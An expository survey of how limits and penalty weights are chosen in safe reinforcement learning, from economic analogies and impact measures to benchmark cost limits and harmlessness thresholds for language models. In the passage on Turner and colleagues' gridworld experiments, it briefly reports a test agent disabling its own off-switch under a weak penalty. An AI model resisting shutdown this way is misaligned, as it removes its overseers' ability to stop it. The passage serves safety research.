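Economists know this as the equivalence of a cap on pollution and a tax on it. Weitzman (1974), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, shows that under the usual convexity assumptions, a regulator with complete knowledge gets the same result from the right price as from the right quantity. Weitzman adds that finding either one takes the same information. This applies to a regulator who is still looking for the best level. If the law already limits the robot to four collisions, its designer can set the threshold without knowing the curve, but needs the slope of the curve to find the weight.

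### Fixed weights in Space Traders

Suppose the ship earns w points for completing a mission and loses one point per unit of time. Each policy then scores w × (success rate) − (average time). These are the scores of the four policies that matter:

| Weight w | TT | TI | DI | II | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 39.5 | 38.0 | TT |
| 80 | 57.8 | 59.5 | 57.5 | 58.0 | TI |
| 90 | 65.0 | 68.0 | 66.5 | 68.0 | TI and II |
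| 100 | 72.3 | 76.5 | 75.5 | 78.0 | II |
| 120 | 86.7 | 93.5 | 93.5 | 98.0 | II |

The best policy changes at weights of about 66.7 and 90, just as it did with the multiplier. DI is never the best policy because w would have to be above 120 for it to beat TI and below 75 for it to beat II. DI's extra 0.05 of success over TI takes 6 more units of time, and II's extra 0.10 over DI takes 7.5 more.

DI is still a sensible choice, since no other deterministic policy is at least as safe and also faster. But it lies in a dent in the trade-off curve, behind the straight line from TI to II, and Ding and colleagues note that linear weights can't find policies in such dents. If a designer keeps raising the weight until the success rate reaches 0.88, the rate jumps from 0.85 to 1.00 as the weight passes 90. The designer gets II, which takes 22 units of time, although DI would have met the threshold in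 14.5.

If the ship may randomize, even a weight equal to the correct multiplier of 90 doesn't select the optimal 80/20 mixture of TI and II, because every mixture of the two gets the same score at that weight. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, Szepesvári calls the belief that the right weight is enough "the scalarization fallacy" and illustrates the problem with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move a third of the time, Alice wins equally often whatever she does. She should still play each move a third of the time, because any other strategy would let Bob win more often by changing his. The ship needs the 80/20 mixture for a similar reason, because it is the only mixture of TI and II whose score an opponent couldn't reduce by changing the weight.

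### Can one reward express every goal?

The failure of weights bears on the reward hypothesis, proposed by the reinforcement-learning researcher Richard Sutton, which holds that every goal can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single reward signal. If the hypothesis is true, it must be possible to express a threshold as a reward.

Szepesvári argues that a weighted penalty cannot replace a threshold in general. An ordinary Markov decision process always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a constrained one (CMDP) may have only randomized optimal policies, so a single reward on the same states and actions cannot always represent the constrained problem. Szepesvári still thinks research on single rewards deserves priority, since multiplier methods for CMDPs build on single-reward algorithms.

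In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) extend both halves of this argument to goals that minimize any convex function of the policy's visit counts. These include CMDPs and goals such as exploring as evenly as possible. They prove that for some of these goals, no fixed reward has the same set of optimal policies. For example, suppose an agent should spend half its time in each of two rooms. A fixed reward either favours one room or values both equally, in which case staying in one room forever is as good as dividing the time.

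Their solution is to change the reward in each round. One algorithm sets the new reward based on the visit counts so far, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm trains a policy on it. The average of the resulting policies approaches the optimum, and with suitable algorithms the error after K rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. Multiplier updates are a special case of this method. Reward is therefore "enough" in the sense that ordinary reward maximization can produce all the policies that the larger procedure averages, which is a weaker claim than Sutton's.

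Whether a reward can express a goal depends on what "express" means. Skalse and Abate (2023) point out in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that if the reward only has to make the desired policy optimal, a suitable reward exists for any deterministic policy that depends only on the current state. For example, the ship will choose DI if the designer gives one point for taking the Direct route out and one for taking the Indirect route back. But the designer has to know that DI is the right choice before writing that reward.

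Skalse and Abate therefore ask for more: the reward must rank all policies in the same order as the goal. Their reason is that learning algorithms rarely find the best policy in a complex environment, so the ranking of the imperfect ones matters. They prove that if any single reward can reproduce the ranking for a problem with several objectives, then some weighted sum of the original rewards can do so too. One of the goals they examine ranks policies by safety below a threshold and by the primary objective above it, much as TLO does. No reward reproduces this ranking except in three trivial cases:

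- both objectives already rank all policies the same way
- every policy meets the threshold
- no policy gets above the threshold

Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, give the exact conditions under which the hypothesis holds. They describe a goal as a set of preferences between probability distributions over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. A reward that depends only on the latest step, with a discount factor that may also depend on that step, can represent these preferences if and only if they satisfy five axioms:

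- Completeness: any two distributions are comparable, even if the verdict is indifference.
- Transitivity: preferences never go round in a circle.
- Independence: if A is better than B, it stays better when the same chance of a third outcome C is mixed into both.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Temporal indifference: putting the same extra step in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a fixed discount factor.

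The first four are the standard axioms of expected utility theory, which John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed. Bowling and colleagues use a small environment with two actions to show that a constrained goal can violate independence and continuity. The 0.88 threshold in Space Traders also violates both axioms.

A threshold can violate independence. DI is better than TI because TI misses the threshold, but replacing half of the missions in each case with II reverses the preference. The mixture of DI and II succeeds 95% of the time and takes 18.25, while the mixture of TI and II succeeds 92.5% of the time and takes 15.25. Both meet the threshold, and the one containing TI is faster.

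DI is better than II, and II is better than TI. Continuity therefore requires some mixture of DI and TI to be exactly as good as II, but none is. A mixture with at least 60% DI meets the threshold and takes at most 14.5, so it is better than II, which takes 22. A mixture with less DI misses the threshold, so it is worse than II.

The four papers largely agree on the mathematics but differ over what counts as a goal and whether the reward may change during training. Someone who finds the independence axiom compelling might conclude that a threshold on an average misstates what the designer wants, since it is odd to reject TI on its own and then prefer it as half of a mixture. For some designers, though, the average is the requirement, as with a regulator's cap on a whole fleet. *Position* (2025), which favours constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, similarly argues that a penalty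 is often more natural for something to discourage or trade off, but shouldn't soften a non-negotiable requirement.

### Penalties that charge only for the excess

An ordinary weighted penalty charges for every unit of cost, including units the threshold would allow. An exact penalty charges only for the excess:

maximize V_r(π) − κ × max(0, V_c(π) − d)

The penalty is zero below the limit d and rises at a constant rate κ above it. The formula still contains the threshold, so the designer doesn't have to find a weight that happens to produce it.

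With κ = 100 in Space Traders, TI falls short of the threshold by 0.03 and scores −8.5 − 3 = −11.5. II scores −22. The 80/20 mixture of TI and II has no shortfall and scores −11.2, the highest of any policy. A mixture with less II saves 90 units of time per unit of success lost, but the penalty is 100 per unit of shortfall. A mixture with more II takes longer without reducing the penalty, which is already zero. The 80/20 mixture remains the best policy for any κ above 90.

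*Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) proves a result of this kind for individual policy updates, stating that the penalized and constrained problems have the same solutions once κ is at least the largest Lagrange multiplier. *Inverse Optimal Control with Constraint Relaxation* (2025) gives a weaker version for control problems, in which every solution of the constrained problem also solves the penalized one. The difference matters in Space Traders, where TI also scores −11.2 at exactly κ = 90, so the penalized problem has an extra solution that breaks the limit. A strictly larger κ removes it.

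An exact penalty can even find DI if the ship may not randomize. DI then scores −14.5 and TI scores −8.5 − 0.03κ, so DI is best for any κ above 200. The multiplier of 90 isn't large enough here because the nine deterministic policies don't form a convex set.

This doesn't contradict the results about rewards, because the penalty depends on the policy's average success rate, which can't be determined from any single step or mission. If a programmer applies the formula to each mission separately, a completed mission has a success of 1 and no shortfall, while a failed one has a success of 0 and a shortfall of 0.88. The penalty is then a fixed 0.88κ per failure, which is an ordinary weight and can't produce DI.

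The penalty needs a sharp corner at the limit. *CSPO* (2026) notes that a smooth penalty, such as the square of the excess, typically matches the constrained problem only as its weight goes to infinity. With a penalty of ρ × (shortfall)² in Space Traders, the penalty rises by 2ρ × shortfall per unit of extra shortfall, which is close to zero near the threshold. The time saved is worth 90 per unit of success given up, whatever the shortfall. The ship therefore settles where the two rates are equal, at a shortfall of 90/(2ρ) = 45/ρ. At ρ = 10,000 its success rate is 0.8755, and no finite ρ brings it to 0.88.

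According to *CSPO*, large weights can make gradient estimates noisier and the resulting behaviour too cautious. Zhang and colleagues estimate each update from data that the previous policy collected, and they show that the worst-case error from doing so grows in proportion to κ. The designer therefore needs a κ above an unknown multiplier, but not far above it. Zhang and colleagues suggest either raising κ step by step up to a cap, or rescaling the estimates so that one value of κ works across tasks.

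An ordinary weight works much better when the limit is zero. In *Safe Value Functions*, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) study deterministic systems that must never enter a set of failure states. They identify the states from which the system can avoid failure forever. A car heading for a wall too fast to stop is not in one of these states, even though it hasn't crashed yet. They prove that some finite penalty on failure makes the optimal controller both safe and as good as the constrained optimum whenever the system starts in one of these states. Any larger penalty works too, because a controller that never fails never incurs it. Space Traders involves chance, but a similar pattern appears if every mission must succeed. II is then the answer, and every weight above 90 selects it.

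The minimum penalty is often impossible to compute, and discounting can make it large. At γ = 0.99, the penalty for a failure 200 steps away is discounted to 13% of its nominal value, so an agent might accept a distant crash in exchange for reward now. Massiani and colleagues also warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can cause poor exploration and numerical problems, so in practice the smallest sufficient penalty is probably best.

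### Prices and limits under uncertainty

So far the designer has known how much reward must be given up for each level of safety. Weitzman considers a regulator who must set either a price or a quantity for a firm's emissions clean-up before learning the firm's true costs. Each further unit of clean-up costs the firm more and benefits the public less. If the regulator fixes the quantity, the marginal cost (the cost of one more unit) depends on the firm's true costs. If the regulator fixes the price, the firm cleans up until its marginal cost equals that price, so the amount of clean-up is uncertain instead.

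Let b be the steepness of the marginal benefit curve, s the steepness of the marginal cost curve, and σ² the variance of the regulator's error about marginal cost. Weitzman's formula for the average advantage of a price over a quantity is

σ²(s − b) / (2s²)

A price is better than a quantity when the marginal benefit curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve (b < s), and worse when it is steeper (b > s). The formula assumes that both curves are roughly straight near the optimum. Uncertainty about benefits doesn't affect the comparison if it is independent of uncertainty about costs, because it causes the same expected loss under both instruments.

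Suppose the regulator expects the curves to cross at 10 units of clean-up and a price of 10, but marginal cost turns out to be 2 higher. Under a fixed quantity, the firm still cleans up 10 units.

| Steepness | Ideal clean-up | Under a price of 10 | Under a quantity of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 3, s = 1 | 9.5 | 8 | 10 |
| b = 1, s = 3 | 9.5 | 9.33 | 10 |

In the first row, the price misses the ideal by 1.5 and the quantity misses it by 0.5. In the second row, the price misses it by only 0.17.

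Weitzman's examples of steep marginal benefits include pollution near the level that makes a river unfit for swimming, and an emergency rescue that needs a certain number of aircraft. Offering a price for flights would be efficient, but too few planes might arrive. For carbon dioxide, by contrast, *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* (Weitzman, 2018) explains that the damage comes from the stock in the atmosphere, and that five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of that stock. The marginal benefit of cutting those emissions is therefore nearly flat, so a tax is better than a cap.

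In training, safety corresponds to clean-up. Its marginal cost is the reward lost for a little more safety, and its marginal benefit is the harm avoided. A fixed weight suits harms that add up evenly, such as scuffed parcels, because it lets the agent be more careful on tasks where being careful loses little reward. A threshold suits harms that rise steeply past some level, such as draining a battery far from a charging station.

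Weitzman also warns that where the marginal cost curve is flat, a tiny error in the price leads to far too much or far too little output. The line from TI to II is flat in this way. A weight of 89 gives a success rate of 0.85 and a weight of 91 gives 1.00, so a designer who is unsure of the weight should prefer the threshold.

Weitzman also shows that a quantity gains an advantage if costs tend to be high when benefits are high. This pattern seems plausible for robots, because a crowded room makes collisions both harder to avoid and more harmful. Under a fixed weight, the agent would therefore accept more collisions in crowded rooms, where they do more harm.

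When many firms pollute, charging them all the same price has an advantage because firms with lower cleanup costs do more of the cleanup. Similarly, using one weight across many tasks leads an agent to take more care on the tasks where care interferes least with its main objective. Setting a separate threshold for each task prevents this, but a single threshold on the total preserves the advantage because the same multiplier then applies to every task.

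Part of Weitzman's result doesn't carry over, because his regulator has to keep the chosen instrument for some time. He notes that the choice would stop mattering if the regulator could adjust the instrument continually and firms responded at once. An algorithm that updates its multiplier during training comes fairly close to this, so the slope condition matters most when a designer sets a weight or a limit once and reuses it on tasks of unknown difficulty.

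A designer can also combine a weighted penalty with a threshold. Weitzman points out that combinations, such as a fixed price with a floor and a ceiling on the quantity, include a price alone and a quantity limit alone as special cases, so they can do at least as well as either. An exact penalty with a moderate κ is one such combination. It acts as a threshold when a unit of safety requires giving up less than κ of reward, and as a weighted penalty when it requires giving up more. For a limit that the agent must never exceed, κ has to be higher than the most reward the agent could plausibly have to give up per unit of safety.

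## How are limits chosen for robots, controllers and simulated agents?

Designers can take a limit from an outside rule or a physical constraint if one exists. Otherwise they may copy a number from earlier papers, allow a set shortfall from the best attainable result, adjust a limit on overall impact until the agent does something useful, or infer the limit from people's judgements. Each method needs different information and tends to fail differently. In experiments on simulated robots, the limit is often a convention with no stated reason.

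### Outside rules and physical limits

Some limits, such as a road's speed limit, a battery's capacity or a doorway's height, exist before anyone trains an agent, and a designer can adopt them without knowing how much they will reduce reward. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced Safety Gym, Ray, Achiam and Amodei argue for constraints partly for this reason. In engineering, making a system safe means keeping it away from hazards, and a designer can specify that requirement in advance, but not the equivalent penalty weight.

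Ray and colleagues add that safety requirements generally have a saturation point, beyond which a lower safety cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The threshold belongs at that point. For example, a robot that clears a doorway by ten centimetres gains little safety from another ten.

The designer still has to convert the rule into the units of the cost function. Suppose a standard for warehouse robots permits one injury per million hours, and an episode lasts six minutes. A million hours is ten million episodes, so the limit is 0.0000001 injuries per episode. To be 95% confident of meeting it, the designer would need about thirty million episodes without an injury. It is more practical to limit a more common event, such as hard contact with a person, and estimate what fraction of those contacts cause an injury. If that estimate is wrong by a factor of ten, the limit on contacts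 will be too.

### The benchmark limit of 25

Most simulated tasks have no outside rule that sets the limit. Safety Gym assigns a cost of 1 to each step with an unsafe interaction, such as touching a fragile vase or entering a hazardous area, but leaves the limit to the designer. Ray and colleagues, who built Safety Gym, allowed an expected cost of 25 per episode in their experiments. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the agent may act unsafely in 2.5% of steps on average. They call such a threshold "a human-selected hyperparameter" and give no reason for choosing 25.

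The limit doesn't look like a saturation point, because an agent that touches vases on 24 steps is slightly safer than one that touches them on 25, and an agent that never touches them is safer still. The limit also treats all hazards alike, so the agent could use the whole allowance on vases or on collisions with moving objects.

Later researchers adopted the number anyway. *OmniSafe* (2023), which presents a software library for safe reinforcement learning, uses 25 as the target cost for a safe policy. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls 25 the "native cost limit" of Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) applies the same limit to all eight tasks in a new benchmark, including four with no counterpart in Safety-Gymnasium.

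A single number is a mild requirement on one task and a severe one on another. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) reports costs as multiples of the limit. These are its figures for PPO, a standard learning algorithm that ignores the cost, along with the reduction that each task would need to meet the limit:

| Task | PPO's cost, as a multiple of the limit | Reduction needed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot reaching goals (Ant) | 1.81 | 45% |
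| Simple robot pushing a box (Point) | 2.31 | 57% |
| Simple robot pressing buttons (Point) | 6.06 | 83% |
| Four-legged robot pressing buttons (Doggo) | 7.57 | 87% |
| Running robot with a speed limit (HalfCheetah) | 36.77 | 97% |

Ray and colleagues used the same limit of 25 at two levels of difficulty, the harder of which has many more hazards. PPO with a Lagrange multiplier earned 35% of unconstrained PPO's reward at the easier level and 13% at the harder one.

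In other cases, the limit does not constrain the agent. In Tomilin and colleagues' experiments, PPO, which does not take the cost into account, still stayed below the limit of 25 on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level, though on none at the hardest. A total cost of 25 also represents quite different behaviour from task to task, because the costs measure different things. One task adds 1 to the cost for every step above a speed limit, while another adds more the further the robot rises above an imaginary low ceiling.

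Discounting can also change what a limit means. An undiscounted limit of 25 over 1,000 steps allows 2.5% of steps to be unsafe. With γ = 0.99, the largest possible discounted total is about 100, so a limit of 25 on that total allows a quarter of steps to be unsafe. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* presents a method that uses a per-step limit, which it calculates from a budget d as d(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, a budget of 25 becomes 0.25 per step, ten times the 0.025 that an undiscounted budget of 25 over 1,000 steps implies.

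Some papers use limits other than 25. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses 20 on Safety Gym. *Balance Reward and Safety Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses 25 for a hopping robot, 0.08 for a swimming one and 1,200 for a humanoid that has to stand up. *SB-TRPO* (2025) sets the limit to zero because its aim is a policy that is almost surely safe. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) scales the limit with task difficulty, allowing 20 for reaching goals, 35 for pushing a box and 40 for pressing buttons. Looser limits keep hard tasks solvable, but a collision is just as harmful in a hard task as in an easy one.

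A shared limit is useful for comparing algorithms, and Tomilin and colleagues describe it as a way to adjust a task's difficulty. But a limit that separates good algorithms from bad ones isn't evidence of how many collisions people would accept, so it is a poor starting point for setting a real robot's limit.

### Slack from the best attainable value

Slack is measured relative to the system's own performance, as in Wray and colleagues' route planner. Saisubramanian and colleagues allow slack on the task itself. Their agent learns a separate reward function that penalizes side effects, according to *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*.

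The designer then only has to judge how much task performance to give up, which can be easier than setting a limit on harm. For example, a manager may know that deliveries can take 10% longer but not how many scratched walls a week would be acceptable.

The drawback is that this method sets no limit on side effects. It makes them as small as the slack permits, which may not be small. In Space Traders, reducing the slack on time from 15 units to 14 rules out the policy DI, and the safest policies left succeed on only 85% of missions. Percentage slack doesn't work here, because the fastest policy takes zero time, so a 20% allowance is also zero.

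Estimates of the best attainable value also depend on how good a policy someone has found. Tomilin and colleagues set speed limits relative to the speed an unconstrained agent with the same body reaches. If someone trained a faster reference agent and recalculated the limit, the robot would be allowed to go faster even though its surroundings were no safer.

### Why an impact score has no natural scale

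Collisions can be counted, but an impact measure, which scores how much an agent has changed its surroundings, has no such natural unit. An impact limit of 5 is meaningless until someone chooses a unit and decides how to weigh different kinds of change. If the score is the total distance that objects have moved, it is a hundred times larger in centimetres than in metres. Someone also has to decide how many metres of moved furniture are equivalent to one broken vase.

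One solution is to use probabilities, which have no physical unit. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, imagine describing the world with billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. They then compare the world in which someone switches the AI on (X) with the world in which it stays off (¬X). One of their proposed measures is

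R = max |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|

V is one combination of values for all the facts, and the maximum is over all such combinations. R lies between 0 and 1, but it can be small even when the AI's impact is large. Suppose the world consists of 100 independent coin flips. If the AI fixes 90 and leaves 10 to chance, the most likely combinations each have a probability of 1 in 1,024, up from almost zero. R is therefore about 0.001, although the AI controls 90% of the world. Armstrong and Levinstein mention that softer versions of the maximum could also work.

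*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) instead measures how many options the agent has closed off. For every possible state of the environment, the measure records how much harder that state is to reach from the current state than from a baseline, such as the state that would have resulted from doing nothing. It then averages these losses in reachability.

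This average also lies between 0 and 1, and it increases with the amount of damage, as Krakovna and colleagues intended, but not evenly. For example, if a room has ten vases, each either intact or broken, and there is no discounting, breaking one vase puts half of all possible states permanently out of reach, which scores 0.5. A second broken vase raises the score to 0.75 and a third to 0.875, while the tenth adds only about 0.001. A limit of 0.9 would allow three broken vases, and a limit of 1 would allow all ten.

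Attainable utility preservation, which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, introduced, sets the scale by division. The designer picks a set of auxiliary goals, which may be random. Q_i(s, a) is the best total the agent could expect on goal i after taking action a in state s, and ∅ is the action of doing nothing. The method computes

- penalty = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|
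- scale = Σ Q_i(s, ∅)

and trains the agent on the reward R − λ × penalty/scale. Doubling the rewards for every auxiliary goal doubles both sums, so the ratio doesn't change. If an action removes all ability to pursue the auxiliary goals, the ratio is exactly 1.

This gives λ a recognizable upper limit in Turner and colleagues' test environments. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode, after which the agent can't pursue any auxiliary goal. The adjusted reward for finishing is therefore 1 − λ, and the agent never finishes the task if λ is above 1. However, division removes the units of the auxiliary goals but not those of the main reward, so if the designer multiplies the main reward by 100, λ has to be 100 times larger to produce the same behaviour.

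Division also creates a risk, because the denominator can get very close to zero. Arbital's *Low impact*, an encyclopedia-style article on AI alignment, describes a proposed penalty for which this could happen in some imaginable worlds. An agent with that penalty would have spent all its effort on reducing tiny probabilities of enormous penalties. The article also describes the opposite failure, in which every action receives the maximum score. This could happen if the measure counts every variable that an action affects at all, since any movement slightly affects everything else. The penalty then does not influence the agent's choices, and a limit would permit either every action or none.

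### Adjusting the limit until the agent acts

If a score has no natural scale, the designer can look for a setting by experiment. Armstrong and Levinstein consider starting with a penalty weight so large that the AI does nothing, then gradually reducing it until the AI takes an action that serves its goal. This has a similar effect to raising an impact budget from zero, because the weight acts as the Lagrange multiplier of an implied limit. The designer must be able to recognize useful behaviour and stop there, but doesn't need a theory of what an impact score means.

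They doubt that this is safe. The weight might go through a million reductions with no effect, and the next one might take the AI straight from inaction to dangerous behaviour. Suppose a robot whose task is to clean a workshop has three plans:

| Plan | Task score | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Sweep the floor | 8 | 2 |
| Use a solvent that damages the machines | 10 | 6 |

Sweeping is the best plan for any weight between 0.5 and 4. A designer who starts at 10 and lowers the weight by 5 each time skips this range, going from 5, where the robot does nothing, to 0, where it uses the solvent.

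Smaller steps would fix that, but they don't always help. If sweeping scores only 5 and has an impact of 4, it isn't the best plan at any weight. As the weight falls past about 1.67, the robot switches directly from doing nothing to using the solvent. The same kind of dent in the trade-off curve hides DI in Space Traders. A designer who instead raises an impact budget from zero finds the sweeping plan at 4, before the solvent becomes available at 6. Raising a budget is therefore safer than lowering a weight in this example, even though the two are often interchangeable.

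Krakovna and colleagues give a reason to prefer a weighted penalty to a limit. Making an omelette means irreversibly breaking eggs, so a strict limit on irreversible change would forbid it however valuable the omelette was. A limit loose enough to allow broken eggs might also allow a broken vase. With a weighted penalty, the large reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through a vase can't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. A limit would have to be set separately for each task to get the same result.

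Armstrong and Levinstein's more basic objection applies to both. Once people know that an AI has done anything at all, they may report and comment on it, which could affect economic policy or the future development of AI. A broad enough measure would count all of this as impact, so there might be no setting at which the AI is both useful and safe. They suggest exempting the intended effect from the measure instead. For example, the designer could leave the content of the AI's message out of the impact score and strictly limit everything else, though the message itself could still be dangerous.

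Turner and colleagues are more optimistic. They write that a designer can seemingly lower λ until the agent becomes effective. They tested agents in five small grid environments, using 30 random auxiliary goals. In one environment, the agent had to reach a goal without pushing a crate into a corner, and in another it had to avoid disabling its own off-switch. An agent that planned nine steps ahead behaved correctly in all five at λ = 0.67.

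A simpler version without planning disabled the off-switch unless λ was above 1, but above 1 it never reached the goal in the other tasks, so no single weight worked. It compared each action only with doing nothing for one step, which made the effect of disabling the switch look small. The planning version solved this problem by comparing later outcomes, in which the agent was either running or shut down.

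Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) ran a larger test in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They used SafeLife, a game in which the agent moves among patterns of living cells and should leave the green ones undisturbed. They dropped the division by scale and increased the weight during training from 0.001 to 0.1. They tuned the method on one task and used the same settings on three others. The table compares the side effects with those of an agent with no penalty.

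| SafeLife task | Side effects with the penalty |
|---|---|
| Building patterns, few green cells (used for tuning) | 28% |
| Building patterns, more green cells | 63% |
| Building patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% |
| Removing patterns | about 75% |

The same weight prevented almost three-quarters of the side effects on one task but only a quarter on another. In a separate sweep on the tuning task, a final weight of 0.5 made the agent more conservative, and at higher weights it stopped moving. None of the experiments included a limit on the number of disturbed cells, and a designer who needed one would have to search for a weight for each task.

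### Learning the limit from people

People often recognize unsafe behaviour without being able to state a limit. Inverse constrained reinforcement learning estimates the limit from demonstrations. If expert drivers always go round a lawn when crossing it would be quicker, the lawn is probably off-limits. This inference depends on knowing what the experts were trying to achieve, because a detour is evidence of a limit only if they had a reason to take the shorter route.

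Demonstrations leave the exact limit uncertain. If the fastest expert drives at 28 miles an hour, the limit could be 28, 30 or a higher speed that no expert had reason to approach. More demonstrations can narrow the range, but Li and colleagues point out that collecting them from experts is often expensive and sometimes infeasible.

Their own method asks people for two simpler judgements: which of two episodes is safer, and whether each episode is safe at all. A model then learns a cost Ĉ for every episode, with zero as the dividing line between safe and unsafe. The standard approach, the Bradley-Terry model, converts costs into probabilities:

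- P(episode 1 is preferred to episode 2) = σ(Ĉ₂ − Ĉ₁)
- P(an episode is labelled safe) = σ(−Ĉ)

σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. This settles the scale neatly, because the threshold is zero by construction and nobody has to state a number.

A model can rank every episode correctly and still get the average wrong. Suppose the true limit is 20, and nine episodes have a cost of 15 while the tenth has a cost of 120. The average is 25.5, so the policy breaks the limit. A model that assigns −1 to each of the nine and +3 to the tenth ranks and labels every episode correctly, but its average is −0.6, so the policy looks safe. Li and colleagues argue that real safety costs are often lopsided in this way, because one collision tends to leave a robot in a position where more will follow.

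Their remedy, called a dead zone, trains the model to place unsafe episodes some distance above zero. In the example, a score of +10 for the tenth episode would bring the average to +0.1 and reveal the violation. They tested this on simulated robots whose true limits were hidden from the learning method. On the task of reaching goals, with a limit of 20, the results were:

| Method | Reward | True cost |
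|---|---|---|
| Training on the true cost and limit | 23.50 | 20.70 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry model | 24.26 | 26.97 |
| Dead zone | 23.41 | 18.50 |
| RLSF, an earlier method that learns a yes-or-no cost | 5.78 | 8.20 |

The standard model also exceeded the limits for pushing a box (41.85 against 35) and pressing buttons (50.78 against 40). RLSF, by contrast, was so cautious that it lost most of the reward.

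The width of the dead zone is another number to choose. A narrow zone left most of the underestimate in place, and one twice as wide as the best setting made the agent too cautious. During policy training, Li and colleagues use fresh labels to adjust the width until the predicted share of unsafe episodes matches the actual share. Without fresh labels, the cost on the goal task was 22.70, above the limit. The method also assumes that people's judgements contain no errors or inconsistencies.

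The labels also don't match the constraint. People label each episode by whether its own cost is within the limit, but the agent only has to keep the average within it. Someone who labels every episode with a cost above 20 unsafe may want no such episodes at all, so an average of 18.50 may not satisfy them.

An agent can also ask a human overseer which features of the environment it may change. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* describes a 2018 method by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that chooses the most informative questions to ask. Suppose a robot's quickest route involves moving a rug and opening a door, while a slower route involves neither. Asking about the rug and the door could change its plan, but asking about a painting on the far wall couldn't. Each answer is yes or no, so the method needs no impact scale, but it can't allow moving the rug slightly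 and forbid dragging it into the hall unless the designer lists these as separate features. It also can't ask about a feature that is missing from the list.

Impact measures could help choose which questions to put to human operators. Arbital suggests using one to sort a plan's effects by size, so that operators can review the largest. An error in the measure's scale matters less here, because the system only needs to put the effects in roughly the right order and people decide which ones to allow.

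### Letting the algorithm relax the limit

Any of these methods can produce a limit that turns out to be impossible or extremely expensive to meet. In resilient constrained reinforcement learning, the designer states a provisional limit d and a price h(ξ) for relaxing it by an amount ξ. The algorithm then chooses the policy and the relaxation together:

maximize V_r(π) − h(ξ), subject to V_c(π) ≤ d + ξ

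It relaxes the limit as long as the reward gained exceeds the added penalty for relaxing it. At the optimum, the marginal penalty h′(ξ) equals the Lagrange multiplier λ.

In Space Traders, the multiplier is 90 around the threshold of 0.88. If lowering the threshold by ξ adds a penalty of 4,500ξ², the marginal penalty is 9,000ξ. This equals the multiplier at ξ = 0.01, so the algorithm lowers the threshold to 0.87. The average time falls from 11.2 to 10.3, and the penalty is 0.45. This is mathematically the same as keeping the threshold at 0.88 and applying a squared penalty to the shortfall with ρ = 4,500. The designer therefore still faces the unit problem, because setting the penalty requires deciding how much time a lost shipment is worth.

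The approach is more useful when there are several limits and the designer doesn't know which will be hard to meet. If the same penalty function applies to relaxing each limit, the algorithm relaxes the ones with the highest multipliers most. These are the limits where safety requires giving up the most reward, but they may also be the ones that matter most. For a robot in a crowded corridor, the algorithm would greatly relax the limit on collisions with people and barely relax the limit on noise. To prevent this, the designer has to set a much steeper penalty for relaxing the collision limit, or exclude that limit from relaxation.

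## How are limits chosen in language-model training?

Developers usually limit a language model's behaviour by choosing a cut-off on a score that another model gives each response. They may place the cut-off where a judge rates most responses harmless, where human labels separate harmful responses from harmless ones, or where higher scores stop indicating better text. One newer method instead limits how far a model's score may fall below an earlier version's. These limits all depend on the scoring or reference model used, so they rarely carry over to a new one.

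A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs a score. Developers train it to give higher scores to responses that people prefer. Its predictions depend only on the difference between two scores for the same prompt, so adding 100 to every score would not change them. A score therefore can't show by itself that a response is good enough.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to earn high scores from a reward model. The difference between two scores reflects how strongly people agree on which response is better, not how harmful either response is. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a difference of 3 means odds of about 20 to 1 that a person prefers the higher-scoring response. A polite reply could therefore score 3 points above a slightly rude one if nearly everyone prefers the polite one. The reward model is also trained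 only on comparisons between responses to the same prompt, so a score of −12 could be good for one prompt and poor for another. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, even a nearly perfect reward model's score is at best correlated with how well a chatbot performs in use.

### Asking a judge where "harmless" begins

Chehade, Ghosal and colleagues apply Simon's idea of satisficing to text generation in *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025). Their method, SITAlign, maximizes one score, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. They found an example threshold in four steps:

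1. They sampled responses from Zephyr-7B-β, a small open chat model, to prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset.
2. A reward model scored each response for harmlessness. The scores ran from −36 to 0.
3. They divided this range into six equal bins, with the same number of responses in each.
4. GPT-4 judged which responses in each bin were harmless.

The share of harmless responses rose with the score, and GPT-4 judged over 90% of the responses scoring −12 or higher to be harmless. The threshold in the example is therefore −12.

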